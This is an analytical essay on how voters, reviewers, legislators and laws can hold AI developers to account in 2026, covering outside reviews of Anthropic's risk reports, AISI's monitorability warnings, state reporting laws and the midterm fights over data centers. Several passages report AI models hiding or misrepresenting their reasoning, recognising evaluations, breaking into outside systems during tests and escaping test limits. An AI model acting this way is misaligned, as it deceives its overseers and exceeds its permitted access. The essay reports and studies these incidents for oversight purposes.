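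Neither result means that voters were judging automation policy. Trump promised tariffs and tighter borders rather than limits on automation, and Europe's radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed blame?* (2022) found that American workers at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor restrictions on immigration. Some may have had other reasons for these views, but the pattern fits workers blaming trade and immigration for harm caused by automation. A government that loses votes this way is likely to respond with tariffs and border controls, and may leave automation alone.

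AI might produce a different backlash from factory automation, because it threatens office workers, who are more likely to have degrees and less likely to support the radical right. These workers might turn against whichever party is in power, or support candidates who campaign on AI. Evidence from factory workers cannot show which is more likely.

### Missing jobs and missing victims

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on the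 assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, and higher interest rates or excessive hiring after the pandemic could explain part of the gap.

Reporters covering a layoff have a date, an employer and a list of people to interview, but they have none of these when an employer never advertises a job. If a company would have hired 100 graduates from 5,000 applicants but uses AI instead, a hundred people are worse off, and nobody can tell which hundred, including the graduates themselves. Each of the 5,000 has lost a 2 percent chance of a job. They have no shared workplace or union, and many will find other work that pays less or interests them less.

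Even a graduate who searches hard learns little from her own experience about whether AI has made jobs harder to get. If each application has a 2 percent chance of success, 36 percent of people who send 50 applications will get no offer. If AI reduces the chance to 1.5 percent, the share rises to 47 percent. If she initially thought the two chances equally likely, 50 rejections should make her only 56 percent confident that the chance had fallen. She could just as easily blame bad luck or her choice of degree.

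The number of votes at stake is also modest. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election. Suppose every missing job left one disappointed voter, half of these voters would otherwise have supported the incumbent party, and all of that half switched. The party would lose about 0.5 points, much less than the 1.3 points it would gain from two extra points of election-year growth. If each disappointed voter also influenced two relatives in the same way, the loss would be about 1.5 points, slightly more than that gain. This assumes they all blame the government, which is doubtful when none of them can be sure that they missed out on a job because of AI.

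### When incomes rise and influence falls

Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people remain well off while their share of economic power shrinks. Wages make up a falling part of national income in this scenario, but people still gain through investments or government payments. AI systems make more of the decisions about what the economy produces.

Economic voting would then discourage governments from keeping people in charge. By Fair's equation, an incumbent who accepted one point less growth in the election year to keep human officials in control would lose about 0.7 points of the vote. She might regain those points from voters who valued human control, but only if they knew about her choice, whereas everyone would feel the slower growth.

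Brazil's experience with oil money offers only limited reassurance about AI. If Monteiro and Ferraz are right, voters stopped rewarding mayors for oil money once they saw that schools and clinics had not improved. AI might improve schools and clinics, and voters would then lack that reason to stop rewarding incumbents.

Voters might also take economic growth from AI for granted after a few years, especially if every party promised to continue it. Growth would then no longer help them choose between parties, and they could give more weight to other matters, including who makes the decisions. This would help preserve human control only if some party offered more of it and people still had enough influence for the choice to matter.

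Voters might eventually feel the loss of influence through higher prices. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land and energy, making basic goods unaffordable even in a rich economy. Voters would notice this at once, and the inflation term in Fair's equation suggests they would punish the incumbents for it. But they would be voting against high rents and electricity bills, and by then a new government might be no more able than the old one to overrule the AI systems that caused them.

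## Who can raise the alarm about advanced AI: company reports, outside reviewers and insiders in 2026

Voters may learn of a harm they don't feel if someone else notices it and complains loudly enough. Political scientists use the term "fire-alarm oversight" for oversight that depends on such complaints. In "police-patrol oversight", officials look for problems themselves, for example by inspecting a sample of an agency's decisions.

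McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) drew this distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* to defend the US Congress against the charge that it neglected to supervise federal agencies. They argued that Congress ran few patrols because it had given citizens and organized groups ways to complain, and could wait for them to do so. Legislators have selfish reasons to prefer waiting for complaints. On patrol, they would spend most of their time reviewing decisions that upset nobody, which wins them no votes. Someone who complains has already found a problem and will be grateful for help.

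Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Inspectors who check 200 at random will find about two of the 100 mistakes. If half the victims complain, legislators hear of 50 without checking anything. But if the victims can't tell that anything went wrong, legislators will learn only of the two or so that inspectors find.

### A harm with no natural complainant

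For an alarm to work, the person raising it has to know about the harm, have an organization behind them, be able to reach officials and have some credibility. The Dutch parents knew they were in trouble, but made no progress until journalists and two members of parliament took up their case.

Credibility is a problem because people who complain usually want something. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, asked when legislators can learn from an alarm. Their answer resembles their later account of when a voter should trust an adviser, where they emphasize shared interests and penalties for lying. Someone also has to respond to the alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let them.

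Gradual loss of control to AI might not meet the first of these conditions. A citizen whose permit arrives faster than before has nothing to complain about. The official who approved it without checking the AI system's reasons may like the lighter workload, and to complain she would have to report her own neglect. The company that sold the system has no reason to complain. A clerk who lost his job to the system does, but he would complain about losing the job, not about officials losing control.

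In autumn 2026, the people best placed to warn about advanced AI were those who could see inside the companies developing it. Most of their warnings concerned how fast AI models were improving and whether developers could control them. Citizens losing influence over their government is a different problem, but the two overlap, because a benefits office that uses an AI system can hardly control it if the developer is unable to.

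### Reviewers who see more than they can publish

Anthropic publishes assessments of the dangers from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that these models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment. Because Claude is Anthropic's own model, there is good reason to want outside reviewers too.

The most active outside reviewer is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

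Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could redact or veto their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

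The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The public could learn from the reviewers that the monitoring had hidden weaknesses, but not what those weaknesses were.

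METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more thorough. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

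Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers could examine the test scores, which suggested a speed-up of 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, but they had to take the rest on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

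Redaction can also change a report's message. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers much more confident than the company was that the pace had not doubled.

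In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A parliamentary committee asks to see the evidence

METR's November assessment did lead an elected politician, Liam Byrne, to ask Anthropic on November 27 for the unredacted report. Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons. Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

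Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a company can withhold material from competitors without withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He seems right, provided the committee can keep the material confidential. Voters still wouldn't see the evidence, but their elected representatives would, and could say whether METR's account of it was fair.

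Congress could go further because it can issue subpoenas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Warnings from employees

On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the sources, some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

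OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

The sources could see the models and test results, but the public could not, and did not know the sources' names. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grudge. Many employees also stand to lose money if their company releases fewer products, which makes their warning more credible. But people who build a technology may overestimate its power, and anonymous sources risk little by exaggerating. The report is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that they are right.

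The story did at least reach people who don't follow AI. TMZ, a celebrity news site, covered it the same day in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026).

### When monitoring gets harder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some models before their release. On December 2 it warned that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. Companies commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

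One problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one set of tests in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

AISI has no product to sell, so its warning is more credible than a company's reassurance. But outsiders can't repeat tests on unreleased models, and AISI depends on access that companies grant. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final version of the OpenAI model's safeguards, and that companies have no obligation to follow an evaluator's advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements.

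Every other kind of alarm depends on monitoring, because nobody can report an incident that nobody has detected. Even a break-in can go unnoticed for months. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review helped uncover it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

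### What companies have to report

Three American states have passed laws on reporting by the largest AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains New York's rules and compares them with California's, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law. The federal government has relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The table shows where these measures stood on December 5, 2026.

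| Measure | Status | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration is open | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit required |
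| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to those in the other two states | Required every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026 | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The auditors may therefore start work without settled standards to check against.

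The state laws carry modest penalties. A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a ministry gradually handed its judgment over to AI across fifteen years, there would be no single incident to report.

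The law's whistleblower protections have similar limits. They cover only employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents and who take their concerns to a superior, the state attorney general or federal authorities. An engineer with other duties who spoke to Mills would have to rely on other laws for protection. Companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Voters could learn from these that incidents had occurred, but not which company was responsible.

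Britain's parliament was still asking basic questions about what AI companies must report. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter published by the House of Commons, the chair of the science committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a broader trigger for reporting. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for AI companies, including whether they accept mandatory reporting of "evidence that human control may be failing". Such a rule could cover a gradual loss of control, but only if someone defined what counts as evidence of it.

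### Can advocates speak for everyone else?

People with diffuse interests may not need to raise the alarm themselves. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that Olson's theory misreads history, because consumers and other hard-to-organize groups often win. His cases include European farm policy and American drug regulation. Trumbull thinks the main task in politics is to convince others that a demand is legitimate, which matters more than organizing people. Because an industry's demands look self-serving, advocates can defeat the industry by allying with officials, and sometimes with firms, around a story about the public interest.

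Something like this alliance was forming around AI in 2026, without anyone having to organize millions of citizens. METR's *Updates* record that donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months, and that its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September. AISI, Byrne's committee and the companies' own leaders raised related concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, called for a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

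Trumbull's argument is a strong reply to the claim that nobody will speak for the public, but it is less reassuring about what advocates will be able to find out. Campaigners for safer drugs could point to injured patients, whereas METR can look inside a company only with the company's permission. Advocates also choose what to study. METR's pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 found that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue operations, but not robust ones. The study did not cover the indirect undermining of human control, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). That was reasonable for a first study, but indirect undermining is the kind of harm least likely to produce a victim.

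People also seem to discount warnings from those who always give them, which is partly rational. Mowshowitz complained that people inside the companies had long been "shouting from the rooftops", yet the November findings surprised many readers and METR's own staff.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that developers are losing control of their models. If insiders would warn of this 95 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, their warning should raise her estimate only to 15 percent. If an outside reviewer would warn 70 percent of the time when it was true but only 5 percent of the time when it was false, the reviewer's warning should raise it to 61 percent. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is low, it gives voters some evidence that it doesn't raise false alarms, which makes its warnings more credible.

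People who warn of slow harms have a harder time keeping their credibility, because a correct warning may go unconfirmed for years and look just like a false alarm until then.

### Patrols for human influence

Routine measurement would be a patrol in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because somebody would collect the figures every year whether or not anyone had complained. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's output comes from human work and how much from AI, and what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. For the state, they suggest measuring AI's role in writing policy and in the courts, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

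Such figures can be hard to interpret. If AI drafts 80 percent of a country's laws, legislators may be reading every line or none. A better test would measure whether people can still catch a mistake. An inspector could add 100 wrong recommendations a year to those a benefits office receives from its AI system, count how many the staff reject, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. Staff might reject few ordinary recommendations because most are good, but the planted ones are all wrong, so a low rejection rate for those would mean that staff are not catching mistakes.

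One office could not detect a slow decline this way. If its staff caught 80 planted errors one year and 75 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. Across 100 offices, the same fall would be more than eight times the standard error, and almost certainly real. The planted cases would have to look ordinary, or staff would learn to spot them and approve the others without proper checks. Legislators would also have to keep paying for the tests in years when every office passed, and McCubbins and Schwartz give good reasons to expect that legislators would rather wait for a complaint.

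## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections: data centers, AI risk and industry money

American politicians heard many complaints about AI in 2026, mostly about data centers, the warehouses full of computers that run AI models. Data centers use a great deal of electricity and often need water for cooling. On November 3, when the country elected a new Congress, voters in ten states also decided local ballot measures about data centers.

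The local measures show how voters respond to a harm from AI that they can see. The congressional races are harder to interpret, because AI was one issue among many and Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

### Forty-one local contests

Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local contests in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the elections website Ballotpedia. Voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of them.

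| What the measure would do | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban some data centers, usually large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine (1) | Approved |
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
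| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone land so that companies could build | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
| Allow data centers in a particular area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold a village's terms with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
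| Require a review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

Most of the contests were not close. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 measures and found that the restrictive side won 46, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Restrictions won 88 percent of the vote in Morgan County, Illinois. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83 percent voted to lock in a ban.

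*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that residents complained about data centers' demand for water and electricity, the land they cover, and noise from their cooling systems and generators. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports concern about local control. In a Gallup poll described in *Data center politics* (McDowell News), half of respondents mentioned environmental concerns, and the effect on resources was the leading reason for opposition.

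In Wilmington, voters could act on these complaints directly. In February the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn the council's decisions in November.

Nearly every step from harm to punishment was easy in Wilmington. Residents could find the site on a map and knew the council had approved it. They also voted on the rezonings separately, so a Republican who disliked data centers could vote to stop one without voting for a Democrat.

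Voters in Festus, Missouri, had only the blunt option of removing politicians. They voted out every city council member up for re-election who had backed a nearby data center, according to The New Republic. The project was still going ahead, although opponents had filed a lawsuit. Punishing those members may still make other councils more cautious.

The one exception was Harwood, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large industrial projects. The ballot text there didn't use the words "data center", which may have mattered. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures that used those words and 64 percent in the nine that didn't. But Harwood accounts for much of this gap, since the other eight averaged about 69 percent.

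Many of these measures were on the ballot because residents had organized to stop a project, so the places that voted were not a fair sample of the country. They also involved fewer than one in 300 of the voters in a typical recent midterm. But national surveys found similar views. Exit polls showed big majorities opposed to a data center being built in their community, nationally and in every closely fought Senate state, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Another poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), put opposition at 72 percent.

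### The Ohio Senate race

Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and data centers also featured heavily in its Senate race. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, had lost his Senate seat in 2024 and was running for the one JD Vance had vacated. He made data centers a central part of his campaign and called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Husted had backed them in the past, but by June he was expressing concern about their electricity use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

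Brown won, but data centers may not be the reason. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) notes that Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century, and its survey of 3,000 voters found that inflation and the cost of living were the top motive. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio, Texas and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In such a good year for the party, many of them might have won without mentioning data centers.

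A better test would compare places within Ohio. If data centers won votes for Brown, his support should have grown more since 2024 near proposed sites than in similar towns without one. That comparison could miss part of the effect, because electricity bills can rise across a whole region, including in towns far from any data center.

Advertising provides some evidence against a large effect. Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This may be because candidates in difficult races were more likely to try the issue. Another explanation, suggested in the article, is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained little by attacking them.

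If that is right, the issue could have mattered a great deal without deciding many races. Suppose both candidates for governor once welcomed data centers, and both promise to restrict them after seeing the polls. Neither gains votes from the promise, so an analysis of who won and lost would miss its effect, but voters get a restriction whoever wins. Fiorina hoped elections would work this way, with politicians changing course to avoid punishment before voters have to impose it.

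### More than half of voters, or 1 percent?

Survey results seem to differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In the CBS News exit polls, AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in his firm's research on what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

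The exit polls asked voters how much of a factor data centers had been. Reason describes the top two answers as crucial and major, and a voter could give those answers for several issues at once. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents instead chose one issue from a list, so an issue would have counted only when a respondent preferred it to all the others.

Suppose 100 voters score each issue from 0 to 10, and anything above 6 counts as a major factor. All of them give prices a 9, and 55 of them give data centers a 7. A pollster who asks only about data centers will correctly report that they were a major factor for 55 percent of voters, and one who asks for the main reason will correctly report that no voter named data centers.

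The questions also differed in subject. A voter angry about her electricity bill might say that data centers were a major factor, then choose "cost of living" from Cygnal's list because "AI" didn't seem to describe her complaint. *Reason* makes a similar point about an October NBC News poll, in which 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue and many more named the cost of living.

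Other surveys that asked about top issues also put the economy first. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, PBS News reported on election night. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) let voters answer in their own words.

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
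|---|---|---|
| Exit polls reported by CBS News | How much of a factor AI data centers were | A major factor for over half |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| AP Voter Poll | The most important issue facing the country | About 40% the economy; about 30% the state of democracy |
| Pew Research Center, July | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | 29% an economic issue |

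None of these questions shows whether AI changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Some of the Democratic voters may also have picked the party for other reasons and then adopted its candidates' view of data centers, as Lenz found with other issues.

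One percent of voters could still matter in a close race. If two-thirds of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 1.3 percentage points. But they would be less likely to all switch in the same direction when candidates from both parties were promising restrictions.

Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that midterm voters sided with the progressive position on AI by double digits. An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Navigator and Climate Power both have reasons to welcome these results. Even if the figures are accurate, a party can have a large lead on an issue that decides few people's votes.

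This applies even more to the risk of losing control of AI. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to the October AP-NORC poll, but they may be worried about jobs, electricity, fake videos or human control. Their answer therefore shows general unease rather than support for any particular safeguard. EconoTimes reports that an AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI as a concern.

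It is also too early to judge how voters will react to the most serious warnings of the year. METR published its assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on November 5, two days after the election. Reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models came on November 24. The next federal elections are two years away, and research on recency weighting suggests that many voters will have forgotten these warnings by then unless new ones replace them.

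The answers about democracy are more encouraging. About three in ten voters called it the country's most important issue, even though they could not see its condition reflected in their pay. Politicians and the press had argued about it for years, and voters could connect it to people they already distrusted. Voters can evidently care about something as abstract as who holds power, but it is much less certain that they would if neither party were accusing the other of taking that power away.

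### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot legally coordinate that spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

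Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to Stan, its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave together with his wife. Public First favors stricter safeguards, and Anthropic is a major backer. Each network has a Democratic and a Republican arm.

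Headlines about the industry's defeat often combined AI with cryptocurrency, but crypto accounted for $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). In Ohio, crypto groups spent $64 million opposing Brown and supporting Husted. That race was therefore mainly a defeat for crypto money, even though Brown campaigned against data centers.

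The largest fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on reporting by AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Bores lost, and Leading the Future spent half as much against him as his allies spent supporting him. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and no regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future may have defeated Bores while making AI a more prominent issue.

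After the primaries, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge's (2026) investigation, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

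Among competitive races, it spent the most in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table adds other races from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), leaving out crypto groups. Some of this money went to candidates in their primaries.

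| Race | AI group and amount | Aim | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Elect Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Elect Rogers (R) | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 | Elect Marques (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Re-elect Collins (R) | No |
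| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Defeat Buckhout (R) | Yes |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Elect Buckhout (R) | No |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Defeat Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | Re-elect Ricketts (R) | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Elect Hinson (R) | No |

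Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. The groups therefore had different goals, and one could welcome another's defeat.

The day after the election, White counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI money had backed a side, and that side had lost nine. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Only about $7 million of the losing side's money came from AI groups, since Ohio alone accounted for $64 million. White reports that neither industry's super PACs lost a race in a safe seat.

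The groups describe their results more favorably. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This leaves out Marques in Alabama and Bores. Public First had spent more on Bores than Leading the Future spent on Graham. Fairshake, the main crypto network, reported backing winners in 86 of 93 races.

A high win rate like Fairshake's can be poor evidence of a network's influence. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. With even odds in those 18, it would still have expected to win about 90 percent of its races overall. A network can achieve a high win rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway.

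Losing a race is also weak evidence that money had no effect. Suppose $4.8 million of advertising reduces a candidate's margin of defeat from six points to five. The advertising worked, but the result counts as a failure. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in close races faced a Democratic landslide, and comparable Republicans without such help lost too. In 2024, when the political climate was different, Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat, but that result didn't show the effect of its money either.

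Researchers could measure the effect better by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where only one of the markets received the advertisements. But the money might also influence politicians it was never spent against. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and no election result would reveal that. White similarly argues that the crypto industry's power in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of its spending. That fear probably declined after November.

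The spending also gave voters a cue of the kind Lupia described, since opponents could use AI money to link a candidate to data centers. "Data Center Darline" was a label voters could understand without reading a bill. Andrews won, but there is no evidence yet on whether the label helped her. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

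### Wider unease or a nuisance next door?

People may have voted against data centers because they disliked the buildings, or because the buildings were the only part of AI on the ballot. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked with campaigns in Texas and Michigan, favors a version of the second explanation. The voters he heard from felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and were not angry about any one thing that AI was doing.

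Others at the Newsweek event had similar impressions. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that broad anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, though he warned against dismissing their complaints about bills and water as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When he told them that data centers help run GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) also describes the local fights as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and daily life.

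These accounts are plausible, but they come from advisers and commentators interpreting what voters told them. People who feel that life is out of control may also say so when asked about immigration or prices. After the election, Cygnal's respondents placed AI companies and data centers among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Buchanan's description of this result groups AI companies with data centers, so it doesn't show which of them people had in mind.

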